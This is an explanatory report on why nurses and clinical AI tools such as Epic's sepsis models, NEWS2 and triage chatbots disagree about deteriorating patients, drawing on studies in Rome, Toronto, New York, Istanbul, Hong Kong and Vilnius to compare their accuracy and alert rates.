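The nurse caring for the woman with pneumonia wants to know whether she needs help now. A deterioration model might instead estimate her risk of moving to intensive care within a day. If the nurse calls a physician, who changes the antibiotic and gives oxygen, the patient may recover on the ward. The model's low score would then count as correct, even though the nurse was right to call.

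When a dying patient has chosen comfort care, the tool's score may be high because the patient is likely to die, but the nurse sees no reason to call the rapid response team.

The results from Rome fit this distinction. Nurses' triage categories predicted admission to intensive care within 24 hours better than any of the five scores, while four of the five scores predicted death better than the nurses did. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that triage nurses look for patients whom urgent treatment can help, who are not always the patients most likely to die. They also suggest that labelling a patient an emergency may itself make an intensive care bed more likely, in which case the nurse is partly predicting the effect of their own decision.

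Sepsis has more than one standard definition, so a nurse and a tool may disagree about a patient who has sepsis under one definition and not under another. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 5,832 cases under the definition most common in research, which Epic's second model was trained to predict. They counted 3,881 under the definition behind the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality measure.

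The AUROC of Epic's second model, like its positive predictive value, is lower when researchers evaluate single scores instead of whole stays. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays and found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began and 0.62 using every score separately. The lower figure is closer to the nurse's situation, because the nurse at 2:45 can't know whether the current score will be the highest of the stay.

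The alert threshold can create a disagreement even when the score is reasonable. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients, but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The woman with pneumonia, who scored 12, would trigger an alert at a threshold of 9 but not at 18, though her condition is the same. Both thresholds would produce many alerts, since about 21 percent of all visits reached 9 and 36 percent of emergency admissions reached 18.

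A single threshold suits some wards badly, partly because patients differ so much between them. In the emergency department, patients in shock stand out from those with minor injuries, while in intensive care almost everyone has abnormal values. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours fell from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

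Borrowing a threshold from another hospital is even riskier. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 30 does not mean the same risk in both places.

### Patients unlike those the model learned from

A learned model is least reliable for patients who were rare in its training data or whose illness looks different from most cases there. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's original sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. For example, infection usually raises the white blood cell count, but chemotherapy can suppress it so far that it can't rise. A nurse on a cancer ward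 knows to worry about a slight fever in a patient on chemotherapy, but a model trained mostly on other patients may rate the risk as low. The second version of Epic's model is tuned locally, but in Wong and colleagues' study it also performed less well at the two academic referral centers than at the other two health systems.

Sometimes the nurse and the tool disagree because a sensor reading is wrong. Pulse oximeters estimate oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, and they tend to read too high in patients with darker skin. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, warn that automated triage can therefore miss patients whose oxygen is dangerously low. According to *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department*, a saturation below 92 percent prompts a nurse using the Emergency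 Severity Index to consider a more urgent level. If a patient's true saturation is 89 percent but the oximeter shows 93, the nurse does not get that prompt. The nurse has the same wrong number as the tool, but may doubt it after watching the patient struggle to breathe. A blood gas test, which measures oxygen in arterial blood, can show whether the reading is correct.

Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found none beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. But their definition of sepsis required a body fluid culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody recognized or treated would not have counted as a case, so the check could not detect a group whose sepsis both the staff and the model tended to miss.

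### When a model repeats clinicians' suspicions

A score can also rise because clinicians already suspect a problem. If a physician who fears infection orders a blood culture, and the model has learned that patients with blood cultures often have sepsis, the order itself raises the score. The resulting alert adds nothing to what the physician already suspected.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Epic's original sepsis model for this problem on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They repeated the evaluation three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

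| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers removed all data after the first of these signs, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that her team suspected some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions,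 perhaps unintentionally. The model may also have done worse partly because a record contains less data of every kind early in a stay.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained a model on billing data from 42.9 million US admissions. The data listed the tests and treatments that patients received on the first day, along with basic facts about the patient and hospital, but no test results or vital signs. The model still predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. The researchers call this close, but it means that when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the billing model ranked the survivor as higher risk about 11 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the other model. The two models also covered different hospitals. Even so,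 the tests and treatments clinicians choose evidently carry a great deal of information about how ill they think a patient is.

A model that relies on records of what clinicians do, such as ordering tests, can keep rating a patient as high risk after the clinicians have stopped worrying. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test because they suspect a serious condition. The result is normal, and the clinician rules the condition out. The model may still rate the patient as high risk because the clinician ordered the test.

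Epic's second sepsis model seems to rely much less than the first on signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90 across the four systems. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop when they used only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second model still uses medications and procedures as inputs, so a hospital can't rule out the problem without checking.

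Suppose the nurse caring for the woman with pneumonia calls a physician at 2:45, and the physician orders a lactate test and blood cultures. If the model uses such orders as inputs, the patient's score might rise from 12 to 20 by 3:15 and trigger an alert. Staff could take the alert as independent confirmation of the nurse's concern, even though the nurse's call led to it. If the physician had not answered, the score might have stayed at 12, and staff could have taken that as a reason to wait.

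### How nurses go wrong

Nurses also miss patients who are in danger. Of the 4,238 patients in Rome who died or entered intensive care within 24 hours, triage nurses had classed 417, about one in ten, as non-urgent. Some of the 417 may have been stable on arrival and worsened later, so not every case was necessarily an error.

A heavy workload affects nurses' measurements as well as their attention. A nurse in a hurry may count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four. Five breaths give a rate of 20 a minute, which scores 0 on NEWS2, while six give 24, which scores 2, so miscounting by one breath can change the patient's risk category. The tool receives the same wrong number, so the nurse and the tool may agree and both be wrong. Dean, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores* that nurses who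 add up scores by hand can also make arithmetic errors.

Fatigue makes a nurse slower to notice a change and less likely to check again. Scientific American cites a 2024 survey in which burnout and staff shortages were already shrinking the nursing workforce, which leaves more patients for each remaining nurse. Noticing changes is also harder on night shifts. At the hospital with handheld devices, the pattern of observations still differed between day and night after the devices began showing nurses when each set was due. Nurses may have been letting patients sleep, but deterioration that begins at 2 a.m. can then go unnoticed for longer.

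Inexperience matters because much of a nurse's judgment comes from having seen similar patients. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that triage is a good setting for learning because nurses see similar cases repeatedly and soon find out what happened to the patients. Ward nurses may get less feedback. A nurse who hands over a patient at 7 p.m. may never hear that the patient was moved to intensive care at 3 a.m. In the Pennsylvania interviews, clinicians expected sepsis alerts to be most useful to novices and to staff who seldom treat infections. None of them had ten years of hospital experience, so the interviews don't show what more experienced clinicians would say.

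Anchoring means holding on to a first impression after the evidence has changed. An ambulance crew might bring in a 30-year-old woman and report a panic attack. She is taking 24 breaths a minute and her pulse is 115. The triage nurse attributes both to anxiety, though a blood clot in the lung can cause the same signs. When her oxygen saturation reads 93 percent, the nurse blames a cold finger. Her NEWS2 score, which does not include the presumed diagnosis, is 6. A learned model that uses recorded diagnoses could repeat the nurse's mistake if somebody has entered "panic attack."

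Bias can lead clinicians to respond differently to the same reading in different patient groups. Luo and Lu cite an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical oxygen readings. The analysis covers clinicians generally and doesn't isolate nurses. Sex can matter too, because women having a heart attack may report fatigue, nausea or jaw pain, and a nurse who expects crushing chest pain may rate them as less urgent.

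A tool can learn clinicians' bias. If clinicians send fewer patients from one group to intensive care than their condition warrants, a model trained to predict those transfers will tend to rate that group's risk too low. A nurse who shares the bias would then agree with the tool, so no disagreement would prompt anyone to investigate.

### Slow changes and what tools detect better

Some patients deteriorate so gradually that no single nurse sees much change. The hypothetical patient below has normal oxygen saturation throughout, needs no extra oxygen and remains alert.

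| | Monday, 8 a.m. | Monday, 8 p.m. | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Pulse | 74 | 82 | 90 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 138 | 125 | 112 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.6 | 37.3 | 37.9 |
| NEWS2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over 24 hours, a patient's breathing rate, pulse and temperature can rise while their blood pressure falls, a combination that often accompanies infection. If every value is still within the normal range and only slightly different from the last set, the nurse on each shift may not notice the trend. NEWS2 misses it because it scores each set of readings separately. A learned model that includes trends can raise its estimate of the patient's risk before any value becomes abnormal, and can also take into account laboratory results showing a rising white cell count or worsening kidney function.

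A nurse in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* recalled that an earlier sepsis alert had helped to identify trends that nurses would have thought too slight to matter. The nurse believed the hospital had dropped the alert because it fired so often and wasn't always accurate. A tool that responds to small changes will also raise false alarms, since many patients whose pulse and temperature drift upward for a day turn out to be fine.

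### Checks that reveal the cause

Some of these checks take a minute at the bedside, while others require a hospital to analyze months of records.

| Cause of the disagreement | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The nurse noticed a sign that nobody charted | Ask what prompted the nurse's concern and compare it with the tool's list of inputs |
| Data are late, wrong or missing | Repeat the vital signs and compare the time of measurement with the time of entry |
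| A chronic condition changes what is normal | Compare today's values with the patient's values when last stable |
| The tool predicts something other than what the nurse is asking | Look up the event and the time window that the tool predicts |
| The alert threshold doesn't suit the ward | Count false alerts and missed cases separately for each type of ward |
| The patient is unlike those in the training data | Measure the tool's accuracy for similar patients at the same hospital |
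| The oximeter reads too high | Measure oxygen in an arterial blood sample |
| The model repeats clinicians' suspicions | Recalculate its accuracy using only scores from before the first related order |
| The nurse is tired or has too many patients | Compare late or missed observations with staffing levels and the hour of the shift |
| The nurse has seen few similar cases | Have an experienced nurse assess the patient independently |
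| The nurse is anchored on a first impression | Ask a colleague who hasn't heard the presumed diagnosis to examine the patient |
| The change is too slow to notice in one shift | Plot the last 48 hours of vital signs on one chart |
| The response differs between patient groups | Compare triage levels and follow-up for patients with the same readings and complaints |

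## Which is right more often

Six studies published since 2023 compared nurses' and AI tools' answers to the same question about the same patients or written cases, checking both against an outcome or an expert's verdict. Machine-learning tools were more accurate than nurses in a large New York study and a small one from Hong Kong. In Istanbul, one chatbot was more accurate than the nurses and another was less accurate. Clinicians and tools were about equally accurate in Toronto and Rome, and nurses were more accurate in Vilnius. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right in a single disagreement, because even when the tool was more accurate overall, the nurse was often right in the cases where they differed.

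### Predicting who will be admitted

The largest comparison of nurses with a machine-learning model took place at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict, at the end of each triage, whether the hospital would admit the patient. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses made predictions for 46,912 visits. The researchers then ran a model trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits on the same cases. It used the patient's age, vital signs, medical history and Emergency Severity Index level, along with the text of the triage note.

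Six emergency departments in a seven-hospital health system took part in the study, so accounts of it differ on the number of hospitals. Mount Sinai's news release, *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, refers to the seven-hospital system. Nover and colleagues give six, as does *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), epocrates' summary of the published version.

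The model gives each patient a probability of admission, so its results depend on the threshold at which a probability counts as a prediction of admission. The researchers' main comparison used a threshold of 0.30.

| | Nurses | Model at 0.30 | Model at 0.50 | Model at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% | 45.3% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
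| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% | 77.1% | 96.2% |

At 0.30, the model beat the nurses on every measure, so its lead doesn't come from trading missed admissions for false alarms. Accuracy means little by itself, as the other two columns show. At 0.90, the model found only 354 of the 9,123 patients who were admitted, yet it was almost as accurate as the nurses. This is possible because most emergency patients go home, and predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right 80.6 percent of the time.

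Adding the nurse's prediction to the model did not help. The combination was right 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for the model alone at the same threshold. Nurses may still know things the model doesn't, which this comparison could have missed. The model already had the nurse's notes and triage level, which was one of its three strongest predictors. The method of combining was also crude, because it counted the nurse's answer as one vote whether the nurse was certain or guessing. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall but better than it when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. That study suggested using the score and letting a nurse who felt certain overrule it.

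### Predicting deterioration

For *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) surveyed clinicians on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. On weekdays between April and August 2019, a research assistant visited the ward and asked nurses, residents and attending physicians which of their own patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. They gave 3,374 answers about 960 stays, including 1,013 from 129 nurses. The ward had no early warning system at the time, so no score could have influenced their answers.

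The researchers compared each answer with the highest risk that a machine-learning model had assigned to the patient in the previous 48 hours. Only 61 of the 960 stays ended in death or included a move to intensive care, so they reported the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1 and leaves out the many patients correctly expected to do well. The clinicians together scored 0.33, the model 0.32, and NEWS, the fixed-rule score, 0.12.

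Nurses alone scored 0.27, below both residents (0.38) and attending physicians (0.37). Verma and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because they did not design the study to compare professions. The model was better than clinicians at predicting moves to intensive care, and physicians were better at predicting deaths.

In Toronto, unlike in New York, combining the clinicians' assessments with the model's output helped. When patients counted as high risk if either the clinician or the model flagged them, sensitivity rose to 49 percent, from about a third for clinicians alone and a quarter for the model alone. One alarm in three was still correct. Combining the two probably helped because the Toronto model used laboratory results, vital signs and basic facts about the patient, which left clinicians more to add. The researchers also had a different aim, to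 catch more patients in danger rather than to maximize correct answers. Some of them had invented a similar warning system that a start-up later acquired, which gave them a stake in the result.

Bonadia and colleagues' study in Rome compared nurses' triage categories with five fixed-rule scores for predicting death or intensive care within 24 hours. The triage categories had an AUROC of 0.872. The best score, ViEWS, reached 0.875, a difference small enough to be chance, and the other four did significantly worse. The study didn't test a learned model, so it can't show how nurses would have done against one.

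A comparison at equal sensitivity favors the nurses more clearly. Of the patients who later died or entered intensive care, the nurses had put 59.5 percent in the top category, and 16.7 percent of all the patients in that category had one of those outcomes. A ViEWS threshold of 6 catches 59.7 percent, but only 10.6 percent of the patients it flags have one of those outcomes. Bonadia and colleagues excluded patients who died or entered intensive care within the first hour, and patients with certain heart attacks and strokes, so obvious emergencies don't explain the result. The nurses had an advantage, since they knew the vital signs that the scores use and could also see the patient. Edelson and colleagues found that a learned score did better than NEWS on hospital wards, so a learned score might have beaten the nurses in Rome.

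### Assigning a triage level

Assigning a triage level leaves more room for error than answering yes or no. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) covers 1,505 children who came to an Istanbul emergency department in March and April 2025. A nurse gave each child an Emergency Severity Index level, and a pediatric specialist who did not know the nurse's choice gave another within half an hour of the child's arrival. The researchers also had two general-purpose chatbots assign levels based on each child's age, sex, complaint, chronic illnesses and vital signs. The researchers took the specialist's level as correct. By that standard, nurses were right for 53.1 percent of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1 percent and Grok 3 for 47.0 percent.

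The nurses' figure looks worse than it is, because 316 of their 706 mismatches with the specialists were between levels 4 and 5, and every child the specialists put at either level went home. The more serious problem was with the 129 children the specialists put at level 2, the most urgent level they used. Nurses recognized only 48 of them, compared with 107 for ChatGPT and 126 for Grok, and nearly half of the 129 needed admission. Grok caught so many because it rated children as urgent too readily, and about 63 percent of those it put at the top did not belong there. When nurses chose level 2, the specialist agreed in 48 of 49 cases.

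Nurses recognized 22 of the 37 level 2 children with a chronic illness but only 26 of the 92 without one. A known diagnosis may have made the nurses look more carefully. Aygun and colleagues report that nurses rated 519 children too low and 187 too high, but the paper's table comparing nurses' levels with specialists' levels adds up to 411 and 295. Rating too low was the more common error by either count.

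*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tests a triage system on 236 visits to one hospital. For each patient, the system gives DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, the nurse's triage note, the relevant parts of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, and similar cases from 3,000 other visits to the same hospital. The system's triage category matched a consensus of senior triage nurses 80.2 percent of the time. Without the guidelines and similar cases, DeepSeek-V3 matched it 54.2 percent of the time, so this reference material accounts for much of the system's performance.

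Wong and Wong also compared the system with the nurses who had originally triaged the patients, judging both by the patients' later outcomes. Of 226 patients with follow-up, 130 turned out to be seriously ill or to need hospital admission or substantial treatment. Nurses had put 117 of these in the three more urgent categories, and the system put 124 there. Of the 96 patients with milder illness, nurses correctly gave 78 a low category and the system 77. The system therefore missed seven fewer sick patients and raised one more false alarm, but this is a small difference at a single hospital.

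In Vilnius, 44 nurses and six doctors sorted written cases into the five categories of the Manchester Triage System, and researchers gave the same cases to ChatGPT 3.5. Nurses chose the right category in 65.5 percent of cases, doctors in 70.6 percent and ChatGPT in 50.4 percent, according to the European Society for Emergency Medicine's press release *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025). ChatGPT put 29 percent of cases in the most urgent category, while nurses and doctors each put 9 percent there.

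The release also reports that ChatGPT was more accurate than nurses in that top category, at 27.3 percent against 9.3 percent. This result is hard to interpret because the release gives the nurses a specificity of 8.3 percent there. In the usual sense of specificity, that would mean they wrongly called most of the less urgent cases immediate emergencies, which they can't have done if they put only 9 percent of all cases in the category.

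### Who is right when the two differ

Mount Sinai's model was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the nurses. Simple algebra shows that this doesn't imply the model is nearly always right when the two disagree.

Take a yes-or-no prediction, such as admission. If the nurse says yes and the tool says no, exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of all patients on whom they differ. Split it into *n*, the share on whom they differ and the nurse is right, and *t*, the share on whom they differ and the tool is right. Then:

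*n* + *t* = *d*

When the nurse and the tool agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those patients add the same amount to each one's accuracy. The whole gap in accuracy must therefore come from the disagreements:

*t* − *n* = 0.038

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*n* = *d* − 0.038, so *n* = (*d* − 0.038)/2. Dividing by *d* gives the share of disagreements in which the nurse is right:

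*n*/*d* = (*d* − 0.038)/(2*d*)

If they differ on 10 percent of patients, the nurse is right in 0.062/0.20, or 31 percent, of the disagreements. If they differ on 20 percent, the nurse is right in 40.5 percent. The same calculation for 1,000 patients looks like this:

| Patients on whom they differ | Tool right | Nurse right | Nurse's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 12% |
| 100 | 69 | 31 | 31% |
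| 200 | 119 | 81 | 40.5% |
| 330 | 184 | 146 | 44% |

Nover and colleagues' preprint doesn't report how often the nurses and the model differed, but their error rates limit the possible range. Nurses were wrong about 18.4 percent of patients and the model about 14.6 percent. If they were never wrong about the same patient, they differed on 33 percent, the last row of the table. If the nurses were also wrong about every patient the model got wrong, they differed on only 3.8 percent, and the nurse was never right in a disagreement. If their errors were independent, they differed on a little over a quarter of patients, and the nurse was right in about 43 percent of those cases. The nurse was probably right less often than that, because some patients are hard for anyone to predict and because the model used the nurses' notes.

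Three of the other studies contain enough information to estimate the split. The Toronto estimate is based on the outcomes of patients whom only one side had flagged. The Hong Kong estimate is based on a count of patients for whom one side's error was more harmful than the other's. In practice, those were the patients whom either the nurse or the system, but not both, classed as urgent.

The Istanbul split has to be worked out backward from McNemar's test, which compares two raters using only the cases in which exactly one of them is right. The version that Aygun and colleagues used subtracts one from the gap between the raters' numbers of correct answers, squares the result, and divides it by the number of those cases. ChatGPT had 346 more correct answers than the nurses and the test result was 175.55, so there were 345²/175.55, or 678, such cases. ChatGPT must have been right in 512 of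 them and the nurses in 166. With five levels, ChatGPT and the nurses can also disagree when both are wrong, and the test leaves those cases out.

| Comparison | Cases in which exactly one was right | Nurse or clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, nurses and ChatGPT 4o | 678 | 24% |
| Hong Kong, nurses and the retrieval system | 22 | 36% |
| Toronto, all clinicians and the model | about 77 | about 38% |
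| Istanbul, nurses and Grok 3 | 783 | 56% |

Nurses and AI tools disagreed about urgency in 8 percent of cases in Toronto and roughly 10 percent in Hong Kong, so the 10 percent in the example above is realistic.

Even these percentages give every correct answer equal weight. In Toronto, the model flagged about 23 patients whom the clinicians did not, and 8 of them died or went to intensive care. The clinicians flagged about 54 whom the model did not, and 14 of them did. The model was therefore right in about 48 of the 77 disagreements, mostly because it did not flag patients who turned out to be fine. A hospital that had followed the model in every disagreement would have had more correct predictions, but it would have missed 14 deteriorating patients, compared with 8 if it had followed the clinicians. The clinicians caught more of these patients partly because they flagged almost twice as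 many patients overall.

The pattern in Hong Kong was the opposite. Seven of the 22 disagreements concerned seriously ill patients, and the system was right about all seven. The other 15 concerned patients with milder illnesses, and the nurse was right about eight of them. Seven cases are too few to support a general rule, but they show why a hospital needs to know what the nurse and the system disagreed about as well as which was right.

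Any such percentage also averages over cases where nurses disagree for different reasons. Nurses should be right far more often than 31 percent of the time when they disagree because the chart lists the wrong oxygen supply, and may be right less often when they are relying on a first impression from hours ago.

### What counts as the right answer

None of these studies had a perfect way to decide who was right. Admission is easy to count, but it is a weak measure of danger. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home that evening, while a frail man who can't manage alone may need a bed although his life is not at risk. In Mount Sinai's records since 2019, only 64.8 percent of patients at the most urgent triage level were admitted, though a stay in an observation unit did not count as an admission. Admission was the right outcome for Nover and colleagues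 to predict because they wanted to help hospitals plan for beds, but a model that predicts admission well would not necessarily recognize a patient in danger better than a nurse would.

Using a physician as the judge is also difficult because physicians can disagree with each other. The Istanbul specialists had more time than the triage nurses and could examine the child briefly, so their judgment was probably better on average. But only one specialist assessed each child, and the researchers did not check how often two specialists would have chosen the same level. If two would agree on 80 percent of children, ChatGPT's 76.1 percent is close to the best possible result, and another specialist would have agreed with the nurses on some of their "errors". Still, disagreement between specialists can't easily explain 81 missed children out of 129.

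The researchers also excluded cases in which a chatbot gave an unclear answer or more than one. A triage nurse who gets such an answer still has to triage the child, so the chatbots would probably do somewhat worse in ordinary use.

Consensus among several experts, as in Hong Kong, is a more reliable standard, but the experts worked from written notes, so they could not correct for anything the first nurse had left out. Judging by outcomes avoids that problem, but outcomes also reflect treatment decisions, which may depend on the triage category the patient received.

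Written cases remove much of what a nurse can contribute. In Vilnius, the nurses could not look at a patient's skin, watch them walk or ask another question, and they still did better than ChatGPT. The cases came from published medical reports, which tend to describe unusual patients, so the results are limited evidence of how accurate either would be with ordinary emergency department patients. In Istanbul and Hong Kong, the nurses had met the patients, but the tools depended on information staff had already collected. A chatbot that rates a child correctly from a pulse and a temperature still needs somebody to take those measurements and notice what the parents left out. These studies therefore test the tools more as a second opinion on a nurse's work than as a substitute for it.

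The age of the models matters too. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022, and the version of ChatGPT 4o in the Istanbul study came out in May 2024. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the Vilnius result is mainly of historical interest, but Galvin (2025) reported it for Euronews as a finding about AI tools in general. Newer models aren't always better at triage, though. Grok 3 was newer than that version of ChatGPT 4o and did much worse. A hospital can only find out how well a model performs by testing the version it plans to use. None of the chatbot results transfer to the learned scores that run inside health records.

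### What data on disagreements alone would add

A study designed around disagreements would record the nurse's assessment before the tool's output appears, so that neither influences the other. It would then follow every patient on whom they differed, noting whether the nurse's assessment or the tool's output indicated danger, how sure the nurse was and why. Researchers might find that nurses are right in, say, 60 percent of the cases in which they are worried and the score is low, but in only 30 percent of the cases in which they are not worried and the score is high. An overall accuracy figure combines these two situations, which call for different rules.

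To estimate the share of disagreements in which the nurse is right to within 5 percentage points either way, such a study would need about 370 disagreements, or about 3,700 patients if nurse and tool differ on one in ten. Toronto's 77 disagreements leave a margin of about 11 points, and splitting them by direction would widen it. Mount Sinai's 46,912 visits would be enough, since they would include almost 4,700 disagreements at the same 10 percent rate. Nover and colleagues planned to separate the cases in which nurse and model agreed from those in which they differed.

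Outcomes alone would not always show who was right, since a patient may recover because the nurse's call led to treatment. Reviewers who don't know whether the nurse or the tool raised the alarm would have to read the record and judge whether the patient had needed the treatment.

Researchers would also need to check some patients for whom the nurse and the tool agreed. In Toronto, the clinician and the model had both given a low-risk rating to about 32 of the 61 patients who died or entered intensive care.

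## When the tool raises an alarm and the nurse is not worried

Most sepsis alerts are false, so a nurse who doubts one is usually right that the patient doesn't have sepsis. But a few of the flagged patients are in danger, and the nurse can't tell which without examining them. How seriously to take an alert depends on how common sepsis is on the ward, how accurate the tool is and how carefully the nurse has assessed the patient.

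### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Suppose 70 of 1,000 hospital patients, or 7 percent, have sepsis or will develop it, and the tool has a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent. It alerts for 23 of those 70 patients and misses the other 47. It also alerts for 158, or 17 percent, of the 930 patients without sepsis. Only 23 of the 181 alerts, about 13 percent, are correct.

These figures describe Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6 percent, and the model missed 1,709 of these. It alerted in 6,971 stays and was correct in 12 percent of them. The example gives 13 percent only because it rounds the sepsis rate up to 7.

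Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results from other hospitals were also closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The results varied so much between hospitals that the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one of them.

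Epic has since replaced this model, so the 2021 study is now mainly of historical interest. But a better model would not have made most alerts correct. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and 2 percent of patients have sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so 14 percent of its alerts are correct. The much weaker tool above had about the same share of correct alerts because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. For half of its alerts to be correct, the better tool would need a specificity of more than 98 percent.

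### What newer sepsis models achieve

In their 2026 evaluation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Correct alerts | Median warning before sepsis criteria |
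|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

At MetroHealth, the model raised a false alarm for only 4 percent of patients without sepsis, but four in five alerts were still false. Michigan's results also show that the share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is. The second version caught 60 percent of sepsis cases there in the 2026 study, compared with 33 percent for the first version in the 2021 study, at the same specificity. The share of correct alerts rose only from 12 to 13 percent because fewer patients in the 2026 study had sepsis. If 6.6 percent of patients had had sepsis, as in the 2021 study, about 20 percent of the second version's alerts would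 have been correct. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is approximate.

The second version also did better at every site and every threshold when Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, only 7 to 14 percent of the first version's alerts were correct. The second version's results may be slightly inflated, because clinicians could see its alerts. An alert may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers counted as evidence of sepsis.

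The number of alerts a nurse sees also depends on how the hospital handles repeats. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Many of these would be repeats for the same patient. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, when nurses know the patient least.

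Other sepsis tools may do better. Wong and colleagues note that the second version's AUROC is generally lower than published figures for COMPOSER, TREWS, and Duke Health's Sepsis Watch. One source they cite, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), tested Duke's model in the emergency departments of another organization, Summa Health. But a ranking based on separate studies is weak evidence, because the studies' patients and definitions of sepsis differ. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the share of correct alerts in studies of emergency departments has ranged from 5.8 to 54 percent.

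### Six deterioration scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues ran six scores for deterioration from any cause on the same patients at Yale New Haven, which allows a fairer ranking. The table shows their results at the high-risk threshold, which is 7 for NEWS. They set the other scores' thresholds to match the specificity of NEWS at 7. Deterioration here means death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care. The fourth column is calculated from their counts.

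| Score | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients caught | Alerted patients who deteriorated | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 12.9% | 76% | 27% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 14.2% | 67% | 22% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 13.9% | 65% | 22% | 6 hours |
| MEWS | 16.7% | 65% | 18% | 5 hours |
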